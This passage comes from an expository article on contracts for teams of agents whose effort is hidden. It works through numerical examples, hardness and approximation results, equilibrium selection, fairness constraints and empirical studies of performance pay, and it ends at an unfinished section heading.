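αᵢf(S) = cᵢ + cᵢ · f(S∖{i}) / (f(S) − f(S∖{i})).

The second term is his rent. It has the same form as a single agent's rent, except that the chance of success without effort is now the chance that the others succeed without him. When both agents work, the project succeeds 80% of the time. Agent 1 earns a rent of 0.03 and agent 2 earns 0.35. Agent 2's rent is larger because the project would probably succeed even if he did nothing.

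The principal can avoid paying an agent such a rent by not hiring him. She earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with both agents at work and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with agent 1 alone, even though agent 2 would add twice as much to the expected reward as his effort costs.

In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman and colleagues observe that the best contracts typically produce large pay gaps of this kind, which may conflict with fairness or with fixed pay scales. They also show that requiring the principal to pay all the agents she hires equally can reduce her best profit, at worst, by a factor of order log n/log log n, where n is the number of agents. This factor grows very slowly but without limit, even when each agent's contribution is the same in every team.

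### Substitutes and complements

An agent's contribution usually depends on who else is working. The table compares two projects, each with two identical agents. The first is the earlier invention project with two separate routes, where the agents are substitutes and effort costs each of them 0.2. In the second, the agents are complements and effort costs each of them 0.12. Neither project produces anything if nobody works.

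| | Substitutes: one works | Substitutes: both work | Complements: one works | Complements: both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward f(S) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Contribution of each worker | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share each worker needs | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total share | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total gain | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Principal's profit g(S) | 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

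A second substitute makes the first agent less important and more expensive, as under OR, so the principal hires only one agent. A second complement makes the first agent cheaper, as under AND, so she hires both and keeps 0.48 of the total gain of 0.56.

*Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effects in reverse. If the agents are substitutes, dismissing one makes the others cheaper to motivate and need not reduce output much. If they are complements, dismissing one can sharply reduce the chance of success, and the others then need larger shares.

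### What errors in f do

An agent's share depends on the difference between two values of f, so it is sensitive to errors in both. Suppose the principal knows that an idle team produces nothing and has estimated every other value in the substitutes example to within 0.02. The second worker's true contribution could be from 0.21 to 0.29, so the share he needs could be from about 0.69 to 0.95. An error of 0.02 is less than 3% of the reward of 0.75, but two such errors can add up to 16% of the contribution of 0.25.

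The same errors matter less when contributions are large. A lone worker in the substitutes example must be paid between 0.385 and 0.417, and each of the two complementary workers must be paid between 0.188 and 0.214.

As with a single agent, the principal can protect herself by paying a little more than her estimates require. With complements, she can offer each agent 0.215, which is enough for any values within the margin of error. If her estimates are exact, the extra pay reduces her profit from 0.48 to 0.456.

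Errors may also lead her to choose the wrong team. They do not in the substitutes example, because even a share of 0.69 for each agent would add up to more than the whole reward. But suppose effort cost each agent only 0.04. By her estimates, she would earn 0.51 with two workers and 0.46 with one, so she would hire two. If the true values of f are 0.52 for one worker and 0.73 for two, she would earn 0.48 with one worker and only 0.45 with two, even if she paid the right shares.

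To see how much data she needs, suppose she watches a team work on N separate projects and records how often it succeeds. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the recorded rate is off by ε or more to at most

2e^(−2Nε²).

For an error of 0.02 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this gives N of about 4,600. The bound holds for any true success rate, and also for average rewards when each reward is between 0 and 1. It is conservative; the usual normal approximation gives about 2,400 trials for a success rate of 0.5. With either method, halving the error takes four times as many trials.

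Accuracy and data are related in the same way when a principal learns a contract directly. For a single agent of unknown type, *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) shows that a principal needs at least on the order of (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) samples to get within ε of the best profit with probability 1 − δ. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) shows that finding the best linear contract takes asymptotically no more samples than evaluating one fixed contract. But a single agent needs only one share, while a team's shares depend on every member's contribution.

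With n agents there are 2ⁿ possible teams. Measuring every team at 4,600 trials each would take about 4.7 million trials for ten agents and nearly 5 billion for twenty. To work out g(S) for a single team of ten, the principal needs only eleven values of f, one for the whole team and one for each team formed by removing a single member.

Even so, it is hard to set pay in large teams because each member may add very little. If each of ten members adds 0.05, errors of 0.02 in the two values could put the estimate of a member's contribution anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09. To estimate it to within 10%, the principal would have to measure each value to within 0.0025, which takes about 295,000 trials by Hoeffding's bound.

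A more basic difficulty is that to record a trial for team S, the principal has to know that exactly the agents in S worked, and the model assumes she cannot see this. She could supervise the agents during a trial period, or work out f from the project's structure. For example, in an AND or OR project with identical agents, she can calculate f for every team from the two success rates of a single part.

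### What the agents know about f

Whether an agent works depends on what he expects to contribute, so what he knows about f matters too. *Transparency in Team Contracts* studies a principal who knows things about the project that the agents don't, such as how difficult it is. She has to decide how much to tell them as well as what to pay them.

Suppose one of two agents is key to a project, and each is equally likely to be that agent. The project always succeeds if both work, succeeds 39% of the time if only the key agent works, and otherwise fails. Effort costs each agent 0.39 of the project's reward. Suppose also that the agents know who is key. When both work, the key agent's effort raises the chance of success from 0 to 1, so that agent needs a 0.39 share of the reward. The other agent's effort raises it from 0.39 to 1, so that agent needs a share of 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64. These shares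 add up to more than the whole reward. The key agent working alone would need all of it, so the principal cannot make a profit.

If the principal tells the agents nothing, each expects to add 0.805 and needs a share of about 0.484. She can then hire both and keep 3% of the reward. The two agents are complements, and Dütting and colleagues show that with complements, a principal's best profit can be any number of times larger than what she earns by telling the agents everything. With substitutes, telling them everything always earns her at least three-quarters of what she could get from the best combination of pay and secrecy.

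### Why the search for the best team is hard

If the principal knows f and has ten agents to choose from, a computer can work out g for all 1,024 teams almost instantly. With fifty agents there are about 10¹⁵ teams, so she needs a method that does not check them all.

The principal can miss the best team if she adds agents one at a time and stops when her profit no longer rises. If effort cost each agent 0.25 in the complements example, her profit would be −0.05 with one worker and 0.13 with two, so a search that started with nobody would never hire the first worker. Even when f is well behaved, g can rise and fall as the team grows, and it can be negative. Feldman calls this loss of structure a core challenge of the problem.

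The search is hard even when f is additive, which means that each agent adds a fixed amount vᵢ whoever else works. Each agent's share is then cᵢ/vᵢ in any team, and

g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ/vᵢ) · Σ vᵢ, with both sums taken over the agents in S.

Each new agent increases the reward but reduces the fraction of it that the principal keeps, and this smaller fraction also applies to what the other agents produce. Whether an agent is worth hiring therefore depends on who else is on the team.

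Dütting and colleagues proved that this problem is at least as hard as PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. PARTITION is NP-hard, so a method for solving it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, would give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems that have no known one. This would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

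Here is the proof, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let the numbers be w₁ to wₙ, with a total of W. For each number, create an agent who adds wᵢ/W to the reward and whose effort costs (wᵢ/W)². His share is his cost divided by his contribution, which is again wᵢ/W. If the numbers of the hired agents add up to a fraction x of W, the reward is x and the principal keeps 1 − x of it, so her profit is

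x(1 − x).

This is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. She can therefore earn 1/4 if and only if some of the numbers add up to half the total. If the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 8, she can earn 1/4 by hiring the agents for 3 and 8. If they are 3, 5, 6 and 10, no team adds up to half of 24, so her best teams are those that add up to 11 or 13, which earn her about 0.248.

The second profit is very close to 1/4. When f is additive, the principal can get as close as she likes to the best profit in a reasonable time. She rounds each contribution down to a multiple of a small unit. She then goes through the agents one by one, and for each rounded total she keeps only the combination of agents so far that needs the smallest total share. With fifty agents, getting within 1% of the best profit takes several hundred million simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

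If the principal must give everyone she hires the same share, she can find the exact optimum quickly. For each possible share and team size, she picks the agents with the largest contributions among those willing to work for that share.

### Other kinds of reward function

When a worker's contribution depends on who else is working, what an algorithm can achieve depends on the type of reward function f. Researchers borrowed most of these types from the study of auctions, where f is the value of a bundle of goods.

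- A function is submodular if an agent never adds more to a team than he would add to a smaller team contained in it.
- A function has gross substitutes if raising the prices of some agents never gives a buyer a reason to drop an agent whose price has not changed. The buyer chooses the team with the largest f(S) minus the prices of its members.
- A function is XOS if it is the best of several additive functions. It is as if the principal had several plans, each giving every agent a fixed value, and used the plan with the highest total for the team she has.

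Every function with gross substitutes is submodular, and every submodular function is XOS. The substitutes example belongs to all three categories and the complements example to none. An XOS function can fail to be submodular, as when three agents can either leave a job to one of them, who succeeds with probability 0.6, or divide it into three parts that each add 0.3 to the chance of success. The team then succeeds with probability 0.6 if one or two agents work and 0.9 if all three do. This function is not submodular because the third agent adds more than the second, who adds nothing.

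A full list of f's values would have 2ⁿ entries, so researchers assume instead that an algorithm can query f. A value query takes a team S and returns f(S). A demand query takes a price pᵢ for each agent i and returns a team S that maximises f(S) minus the sum of its members' prices.

Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. An algorithm can answer any value query with a modest number of demand queries, but the reverse is not true in general. Gross substitutes functions are an exception. Feldman explains that an algorithm can answer a demand query for such a function greedily, by repeatedly adding the agent who contributes the most after subtracting his price and stopping when no one left is worth his price.

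### Choosing a team by setting prices

The prices in a demand query have to be high enough to exclude agents who contribute too little. If each agent's price equals his cost, the query returns the team with the largest total gain, which is the right team if the principal can see effort. In the substitutes example, that team is both workers, and hiring them earns her −0.45 when effort is hidden.

Dütting and colleagues found that prices should be proportional to the square root of cost. In the version that Feldman and colleagues published in September 2026, the price of agent i is √(cᵢx), where x is a guess based on the reward of the best team. The argument for submodular f has four steps:

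1. Every agent in the team that the query returns contributes at least his price. Otherwise, dropping him would give a better answer.
2. If agent i contributes mᵢ ≥ √(cᵢx), then cᵢ ≤ mᵢ²/x, so the share he needs, cᵢ/mᵢ, is at most mᵢ/x.
3. The contributions of a team's members add up to at most f(S). If the members join one at a time, each adds at least as much on joining as he contributes to the full team. All the shares together are therefore at most f(S)/x.
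4. The principal earns at least (1 − f(S)/x) · f(S). This is highest when f(S) = x/2, where it equals x/4.

If the team's reward is more than x/2, the principal removes agents one by one until it is close to x/2. When f is submodular, removing an agent never reduces what each remaining agent adds, so the argument still applies to the smaller team.

She also needs the query to return a team with a reward of at least x/2. Suppose the best team, S*, gives away a quarter of its reward in shares, and she sets x = f(S*). Let mᵢ now be agent i's contribution to S*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prices of its members add up to

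Σ √(cᵢx) = √x · Σ √(cᵢ/mᵢ) · √mᵢ ≤ √x · √(Σ cᵢ/mᵢ) · √(Σ mᵢ) ≤ √f(S*) · √(1/4) · √f(S*) = f(S*)/2.

After subtracting the prices, S* is worth at least f(S*)/2. The query returns a team worth at least as much, so that team's reward is at least x/2. The principal makes a profit of at least f(S*)/4. Her profit from the best team would be three-quarters of f(S*), so she gets at least a third of the best possible profit. If she must pay the best team more or less than a quarter of its reward, another value of x does at least as well.

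In practice the principal does not know f(S*), so she tries a series of values for x, each larger than the last by a small fixed percentage, and keeps the team with the highest g. The argument also assumes that no agent accounts for much of the reward. If one does, removing him might reduce the reward far below x/2. The algorithm therefore also considers hiring each agent alone, and the guarantee drops from 1/3 to 1/3.287.

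In the substitutes example, setting x to 0.5 gives each worker a price of 0.316. After subtracting prices, one worker is worth 0.184 and two together are worth 0.118, so the query returns one worker, which is the best team.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

For submodular f, Feldman and colleagues raised the guarantee from the 1/258 of Dütting and colleagues to 1/3.287. The new guarantee requires both value and demand queries. With value queries alone, an algorithm can answer demand queries only approximately. In that setting, Feldman and colleagues raised the guarantee from 1/642.7 to 1/6.128. They made both improvements partly by adjusting the prices to the share of the reward that the principal pays the best team, whereas the original algorithm used a fixed rule.

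*Transparency in Team Contracts* improved on both results in November 2026, with an algorithm that guarantees 1/2.311 of the best profit, or about 43%, using only value queries. The algorithm removes expensive agents from a team, then refills the team up to a fixed budget for costs, and repeats these steps as long as necessary. It also works when an idle team has some chance of success, a case the earlier algorithms excluded by assumption.

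*On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2023) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm with value queries can guarantee more than 70% of the best profit for every submodular f. The best possible guarantee therefore lies between 43% and 70%. These are worst-case figures, so an algorithm may find a much better team for a particular project.

The table shows what fast algorithms can guarantee for different kinds of f. The limits marked with an asterisk assume that P and NP are different.

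| Reward function | Best guarantee, as a fraction of the best profit | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | As close to 1 as the principal likes | Not exactly 1* |
| Gross substitutes | 43% | Not arbitrarily close to 1* |
| Submodular | 43% | 70% with value queries* |
| XOS, both kinds of query | 1/258 | Not arbitrarily close to 1 |
| XOS, value queries only | Of order 1/n | Of order 1/n^(1/6) |
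| Subadditive | 1/n | Of order 1/√n |
| Supermodular (agents never add less to a larger team) | None that stays fixed as n grows | No fixed fraction* |

Feldman and colleagues also proved the result for gross substitutes in September 2026, settling an open question. Gross substitutes make many other problems easy, including finding the best contract for a single agent who can combine several actions. In a team, however, each agent's share depends on what would happen without him, and that can be complicated even when f is simple.

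Their proof uses projects in which agents fill slots, and f is the value of the best assignment. When an agent leaves, others may move to cover his slot, so his contribution depends on who else is available. The proof represents a network as such a project. For each point in the network, the principal hires one of two agents, which puts the point on one of two sides. For each link, she hires two specialists. If one of the agents she chose for the points can cover for a specialist, the specialist contributes 2 units instead of 3 and needs a share 1.5 times as large. She pays the least when as many links as possible run between the two sides. Finding such a division is Max-Cut, a well-known hard problem.

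The theorem rules out getting arbitrarily close to the best profit, but it would still allow a guarantee of, say, 99.9% of it. In the projects used in the proof, every team that corresponds to a division of the network earns the principal nearly the whole reward, and choosing the wrong one of these teams loses less than 0.1% of that reward. But nobody has yet found an algorithm that guarantees close to 99.9% of the best profit for all gross substitutes.

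Some special cases are easier. Suppose each department in a project has a limited number of places, so that only the best three designers and the best two engineers count. The principal has no reason to hire beyond these limits, and within them each person adds a fixed amount. Feldman and colleagues show that she can then get as close to the best profit as she likes, much as with additive f.

They also studied "ultra" functions, which include gross substitutes but also allow some complementarity. If f is ultra, then for any two teams, any member of the smaller team who is not in the larger one can trade places with someone from the larger team without reducing the teams' combined reward. Any f that depends only on the number of workers is ultra. When f is ultra, the best contract is still easy to find for a single agent, but for teams no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction of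 the best possible result, and that fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. This holds even if P = NP, because the obstacle is the number of queries needed.

In the proof's example with ten agents, f depends only on how many of them work, except that one secret team of five does slightly worse than any other five. Costs are set so that six workers normally need the whole reward between them. If the six include the secret five, the sixth worker contributes slightly more than usual and needs a slightly smaller share, which leaves the principal with a profit of 0.009. No other team earns her anything. With 100 agents there are about 10²⁹ possible secret teams, and a value query reveals nothing unless it happens to name the right one. But the profit she misses is then only 0.00014, so although the result shows the lack of a general method, little money is at stake in this example.

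In their proof for subadditive functions, Dütting and colleagues construct an f for which one team earns the principal much more than any other. With 10,000 agents, it earns more than ten times as much, even though f is always within 3% of a submodular function. Each of the team's members contributes 2 units, while members of other teams of that size or larger contribute at most 1. A principal who knew every value of f to within 3% could not tell that such a team existed.

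## Will the team that is paid to work actually work?

The minimum shares make the intended team a Nash equilibrium, but the same contract may have other equilibria in which the agents do less work. In the complements project, one worker produces an expected reward of 0.2, two workers produce 0.8, and effort costs each agent 0.12. The principal offers each agent a share of 0.2 and expects to keep 0.48 if both work. The agents face the following game, in which agent 1's payoff comes first.

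| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.08, 0.04 |
| Agent 1 is idle | 0.04, −0.08 | 0, 0 |

Both agents working is an equilibrium, but so is neither working. An agent who works alone adds 0.2 to the expected reward and receives 0.04 of it, but his effort costs him 0.12. If both stay idle, the principal earns nothing.

Both agents prefer the equilibrium in which they work, but working is risky. An agent who works loses 0.08 if his colleague is idle, and does no better than an idle agent if his colleague works. A slightly larger share would break that tie without removing much of the risk. If an agent believes that his colleague will work with probability p, he expects his own effort to add 0.2 + 0.4p, so he needs a share of

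0.12/(0.2 + 0.4p).

This is 0.2 if he is sure his colleague will work, 0.3 if he thinks the chances are even, and 0.6 if he expects to work alone.

When agents' efforts are substitutes, an agent adds the least to the team's expected reward when everyone else on the team is working. A share of the reward that is large enough to make the agent work in that case is therefore large enough in every other case. If the principal pays slightly more than the minimum shares, each member of the team does best to work whatever the others do.

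The problem can arise without such strong complements. In the earlier example, three agents succeed with probability 0.6 if one or two of them work and 0.9 if all three do. If effort costs each of them 0.01, the principal can offer each a share of 1/30 and expect to keep 0.81 if all three work. But when only one agent works, a second would add nothing, so he would not work for any share. One agent working alone is therefore also an equilibrium, and the principal then expects to keep 0.54. Every linear contract that can get all three to work also has an equilibrium in which only one does.

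### Where do the agents settle?

If agents switch between working and shirking one at a time, and only when switching benefits them, they always reach an equilibrium. Each such switch raises the function φ(S), which is f(S) minus the sum, over the workers in S, of each one's cost divided by his share. φ cannot rise forever because there are only finitely many sets of workers.

The equilibrium the agents reach can depend on where they start. With shares of 0.2 in the complements project, φ is 0 when nobody works and −0.4 when one or both agents work, so if both are idle at first, neither will start. With shares between 0.3 and 0.6, φ is highest when both work, but an idle team still stays idle because an agent needs a share of 0.6 to start alone.

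The agents could escape by agreeing to start together. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2010) points out that in the principal's best equilibrium without random choices, no group of agents could change their choices together in a way that benefits every one of them. The principal may therefore be safe with shares of 0.2 if the agents can talk. If they cannot, and she wants to be certain that both work, she needs a contract that has no other equilibrium, which economists call unique implementation.

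### Why identical agents may need unequal pay

To rule out an idle team, the principal must make one agent willing to work alone, which takes a share of the reward just above 0.6. The other agent, knowing that the first will work, needs only slightly more than 0.2. The two shares add up to about 0.8, and the principal's profit falls from 0.48 to about 0.16. She could not offer both agents the larger share, because the two shares would total 1.2 times the reward.

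*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in 2004) showed that this pattern is general. In the basic model, a project succeeds only if every agent's task succeeds. An agent who works always completes his task, while an idle agent only sometimes does. The cheapest contract that guarantees work ranks the agents. It pays the first enough to work even if nobody else does, the second enough to work if only the first does, and so on.

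With three agents, an effort cost of 1 and an even chance that an idle agent's task succeeds, the payments for success are just above 8, 4 and 2. A principal who could rely on the agents to play her preferred equilibrium would pay each of them 2, for a total of 6 instead of just over 14.

Winter also proved that the cheapest contract pays every agent a different amount if and only if each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. Equal pay is cheapest when the last worker adds no more than any earlier one, as with substitutes. If some earlier worker adds less than the last, a team on equal pay can settle into an equilibrium where that worker and everyone after him shirk.

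Small differences between agents can have large effects on pay. In lecture slides on the paper, Winter (2024) gives an example in which the three agents have costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002 and receive payments of 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The ranking multiplies one agent's cost by 8, another's by 4 and the third's by 2. The cost differences affect only the order, because the principal saves money by giving the largest multiplier to the agent with the lowest cost. The large gap in pay comes from the need to reassure the other agents.

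Investors face a similar problem when a project needs a minimum amount of capital, because each may hold back for fear that the others will. Halac, Kremer and Winter found in *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (2020) that a firm guarding against this often does best by offering larger investors a higher rate of return.

### Cheaper ways to guarantee work

In Winter's model, the agents know what everyone is paid. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport showed that a principal can do better by making private offers (*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, 2020).

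In the complements project, suppose the principal flips a coin to decide whether agent 1 gets a share just above 0.6 or just above 0.2. Agent 2 knows about the coin but not how it landed. With the larger share, agent 1 works whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 knows that agent 1 will work with probability at least one half. A share just above 0.3 is then enough to make agent 2 work. Agent 1 can infer this, so he works even with the smaller share. The shares add up to 0.7 on average, which raises the principal's profit from 0.16 to 0.24.

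The principal can do better still by making both agents uncertain. Suppose she picks one of three pairs of offers with equal probability: 0.6 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.2, each rounded up slightly. An agent who receives 0.3 believes there is an even chance that his colleague has an offer already known to be sufficient. Repeating this reasoning, starting from the offer of 0.6, shows that all the other offers are sufficient too, and the average total falls to 0.67. With longer chains, the extreme offers become rarer, each agent's share approaches 0.3, and the principal's profit approaches 0.32.

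A worker's required share falls quickly at first as he becomes more confident that his colleague will work, and then more slowly, so it is cheaper to give both agents some confidence than to give one agent all of it. The best private scheme therefore pays identical agents almost equally. But Halac and colleagues found that if agents can prove to one another what they have been offered, the principal loses the whole advantage over public offers. They suggest this is one reason firms discourage employees from discussing pay.

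Letting one agent see what the other has done can be cheaper than either scheme. If agent 2 moves second and has a share of 0.2, he works if agent 1 has worked and stays idle otherwise. Agent 1's choice therefore determines whether the reward is 0.8 or zero, and a share of 0.15 is enough to cover his effort. The principal keeps 0.52, which is more than she could earn if the agents moved simultaneously and chose her preferred equilibrium. Agent 2 must be able to observe agent 1's effort, but the principal does not have to observe any.

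| Arrangement in the complements project | Shares | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose the equilibrium she prefers | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Public offers that guarantee work | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Public, equal offers that guarantee work | 0.6 to one agent only | 0.08 |
| Private offers that guarantee work | About 0.3 each on average | Almost 0.32 |
| Agent 2 sees whether agent 1 worked | 0.15 and 0.2 | 0.52 |

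Uncertainty about the project can also remove the need for unequal pay. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, studied a planner who subsidises people for joining a project. Suppose joining costs each of two players 10, and each receives 12 if both join and nothing otherwise. If everyone knows these numbers exactly, the planner must offer one player the full 10 to be sure that both join. If each player instead has a slightly imprecise private estimate of the payoffs, subsidies of 4 each are enough, for a total of 8.

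The uncertainty helps because it limits what the players can reasonably believe about each other. The planner only has to persuade a player who thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out. For that player, 4 plus half of 12 covers the cost of 10. The same belief leads to a share of 0.3 in the private scheme. But Heijmans's subsidies must be public, because each player's confidence depends on knowing that the other has an incentive too.

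### Can random effort help the principal?

In a mixed equilibrium, agents choose at random whether to work. Babaioff and colleagues found that this can benefit the principal when agents are substitutes.

*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of the example. Effort costs each of two agents 1, one worker produces 180, and two produce 200. Hiring one agent earns the principal 179. If both always work, each adds only 20 and so needs a 1/20 share of the output to cover the cost of effort, which leaves the principal 180.

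Now suppose each agent works 90% of the time. An agent's effort adds 180 when his colleague is idle and 20 when his colleague works, which averages 36 given how often the colleague works. A 1/36 share of the reward makes him indifferent between working and idling, so he is willing to randomise. The expected reward falls from 200 to 194.4, but the principal gives away only 1/18 of it instead of 1/10, so she earns 183.6.

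The principal could earn more by coordinating the agents, in what economists call a correlated equilibrium. Suppose that with 70% probability she privately tells both to work, and otherwise she tells one to work and the other to rest, choosing each equally often. An agent told to work knows there is an 18% chance that he is working alone, so his effort adds about 48 on average, and a share of about 0.021 is enough to motivate him. An agent told to rest knows that his colleague is working, so he would add only 20 and prefers to rest. The principal earns about 186, partly because at least one agent always works.

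Mixed equilibria are fragile, however. If an agent's share is slightly above 1/36, he prefers to work all the time, and his colleague then prefers to stop working. With shares of exactly 1/36, there is also an equilibrium in which one agent always works and the other never does. Agents who adjust one at a time end up in that equilibrium, and the principal earns 170, less than if she had hired only one of them.

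When agents' efforts are complements, the principal gains nothing from random effort. If every agent who sometimes works always worked instead, each one's work would add at least as much as before, so the same shares would still motivate them and the expected reward would be at least as high. Dütting and colleagues proved that the same argument holds for correlated equilibria when each agent has only one task to do or skip.

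### How much can it help?

Babaioff and colleagues simulated OR projects, and the largest gain they found from randomness was about 2.3%. They conjectured that the ratio between the best mixed equilibrium and the best one without randomness never exceeds a fixed number, however many agents there are. Dütting and colleagues proved this in 2025 for submodular and XOS reward functions.

Their result also covers coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent only has to prefer following the recommendations to committing to one action in advance. This matters because many simple learning methods lead to such equilibria in the long run. The main case of the proof, in which no agent has a share above 3/4, shows how to replace a random pattern of work with a definite team:

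1. Divide the agents into two groups whose shares each add up to at most 3/4. Keep the group that produces more on average, which is at least half of the original expected reward.
2. Raise each remaining share by a sixth. The total is then at most 7/8, so the principal keeps at least 1/8 of the reward.
3. Under the original shares, the group's average φ was at least zero, because each agent's effort was worth its cost to him. Raising the shares reduces the cost terms in φ by a seventh, so the average φ is now at least 1/7 of what the group produces.
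4. The team with the highest φ is an equilibrium. Its φ is at least the average, and its reward is at least its φ.

The principal therefore earns at least 1/2 × 1/7 × 1/8 = 1/112 of the original expected reward. The known examples lose only a few per cent, far less than this bound allows, so the proof shows that the loss is limited but not how small it usually is. For subadditive functions, the ratio has no fixed limit and can grow at least as fast as √n. For functions with both substitutes and complements, it has no limit even with four agents.

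### Pay that agents will accept as fair

The principal may be unable to use unequal pay even when it would be cheapest for her. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* gives the example of Suma Wholefoods, a British wholesaler that pays its workers equally because it regards them all as co-owners. The worst-case cost of equal pay is a factor of order log n/log log n. It arises in an example where teams combine a few valuable agents with many minor ones, and each agent's contribution does not depend on who else works.

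| Group | Number of agents | Contribution of each | Share each needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Specialists | 10 | 1/30 | 1/60 |
| Assistants | 100 | 1/300 | 1/600 |

If the principal can pay each agent's minimum share, she hires all 111 agents, gives away half the reward and earns 0.5. If she must pay everyone equally, she earns the most by hiring only one of the groups, which leaves her with 0.28. To hire the star as well as the specialists, she would have to raise every specialist's share tenfold. More groups would widen the gap, but each must be many times larger than the last, so the loss grows slowly with the number of agents. Feldman and colleagues found that equal pay can cost far more with subadditive functions, by a factor of at least order √n.

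Equal pay may also be stricter than fairness requires. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) calls a contract fair if no two team members would have reason to swap shares, allowing for how everyone's effort would change afterwards. Suppose one agent adds 0.5 to the expected reward, another adds 0.25, and effort costs each 0.05. Their minimum shares are 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent who adds twice as much gets a share half as large.

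If the two agents exchanged shares, the less productive one would stop working and the expected reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. The more productive agent would still gain, since a fifth of 0.5 is more than a tenth of 0.75. To remove his envy, the principal must raise his share from 0.1 to 0.133. This lowers her profit from 0.525 to 0.5, which is still more than the 0.45 she earns from the best equal-pay contract.

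In general, agent i does not envy a better-paid colleague j who would stop working after the exchange if

αᵢ f(S) ≥ αⱼ f(S∖{j}).

This rule allows a larger pay gap when the team depends more on j. Chen and colleagues proved that when f is submodular, an optimal fair contract pays each worker the larger of his minimum share and a common floor.

They also showed that the best fair contract earns at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. The cost of equal pay can grow without limit as teams get larger, so the cost of this kind of fairness can too. In the example with 111 agents, the best fair contract hires the star and two or three specialists and earns about 0.31.

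### Does it help to keep agents uninformed?

A principal who knows more about f than the agents do can also influence their choices through what she tells them. When the agents are substitutes, she gains little from secrecy. Suppose effort costs each of two agents 0.05. One will add 0.6 to the expected reward and the other 0.2, and each is equally likely to be the stronger one. If she tells them nothing, each expects to add 0.4 and needs a 0.125 share of the reward to work, so she hires both and earns 0.6. If she tells them who is stronger, she does best to hire only that agent and earns 0.55.

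*Transparency in Team Contracts* shows why full disclosure always secures at least three-quarters of the principal's best profit when the agents are substitutes. The argument starts with the team she would hire if she told the agents nothing. Once she knows the true f, she can dismiss some of the agents who add less than expected. If an agent adds a fraction t of his expected contribution, a suitable average of keeping and dismissing him loses at most t(1 − t) of that contribution, and t(1 − t) is never more than a quarter.

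With complements, the principal sometimes needs secrecy to make any profit, as in the earlier project where only one of two agents is key. If neither agent knows who is key, shares of 0.484 make it an equilibrium for both to work.

But it is also an equilibrium for neither agent to work. An agent who works alone has an even chance of being key, in which case the project succeeds 39% of the time. He therefore expects to add only 0.195, half of what his effort costs him, and would need twice the whole reward to work. Even an agent who thought his colleague equally likely to work or stay idle would need a share of 0.78, and the principal cannot afford to give both agents that much. Her profit from secrecy in this project therefore depends entirely on each agent trusting the other to work.

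## Do people and AI agents behave as the model assumes?

The models assume that an agent weighs the extra pay from effort against its cost. Studies of people support this where a worker's own output is easy to count, but the evidence on teams and on risk is mixed. For AI, how well the assumption holds depends largely on whether the agent is the model itself or the company that sells the model's work.

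### People paid for their own output

Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, tested the basic prediction that people work harder when their pay depends on output. He used records of about 3,000 workers over 19 months at the Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In the mid-1990s, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to a payment per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum.

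Output per worker at Safelite rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people installing more windscreens. Much of the rest came from changes in who worked there, since fast installers now had more reason to join and to stay. Pay rose by about 10%, and profits rose too. The single-agent model predicts the extra effort but not the change in the workforce, because it takes the agent as given. The job also suited this kind of pay unusually well, because Safelite could count windscreens and trace a badly fitted one to its installer.

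### Free riding in the laboratory and in a factory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity under Group Incentives*, tested free riding in groups of six. Each person chose an effort between 0 and 100. An effort of e cost e²/100, and the group earned 1.5 for each unit of total effort, plus or minus a random amount. When the group shared its revenue equally, a member received 0.25 for each unit they added, so their best choice was 12.5, while the efficient effort was 75. Participants started well above 12.5 and drifted down towards it over 25 rounds.

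A group bonus for reaching a target makes efficient effort an equilibrium, but target schemes did worse than schemes in which teams competed. Monitoring raised effort only when checks were likely, so effective monitoring is expensive. A group's experience under one scheme also affected how hard its members worked under the next. In the standard model, that history can matter only by shaping what members expect of each other when there is more than one equilibrium.

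Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, used weekly records from a garment plant that moved over three years from individual piece rates to teams with a shared piece rate. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although free riding should have reduced output. Highly productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them earned less there. Among teams with the same average ability, those with more varied abilities produced more.

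The plant changed how people worked as well as how it paid them. Team members could help and teach one another, so the same effort may have produced more, which would be a change in f in the notation of the team models. Some free riding may still have occurred and been outweighed by these gains, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

### Unequal pay for equal workers

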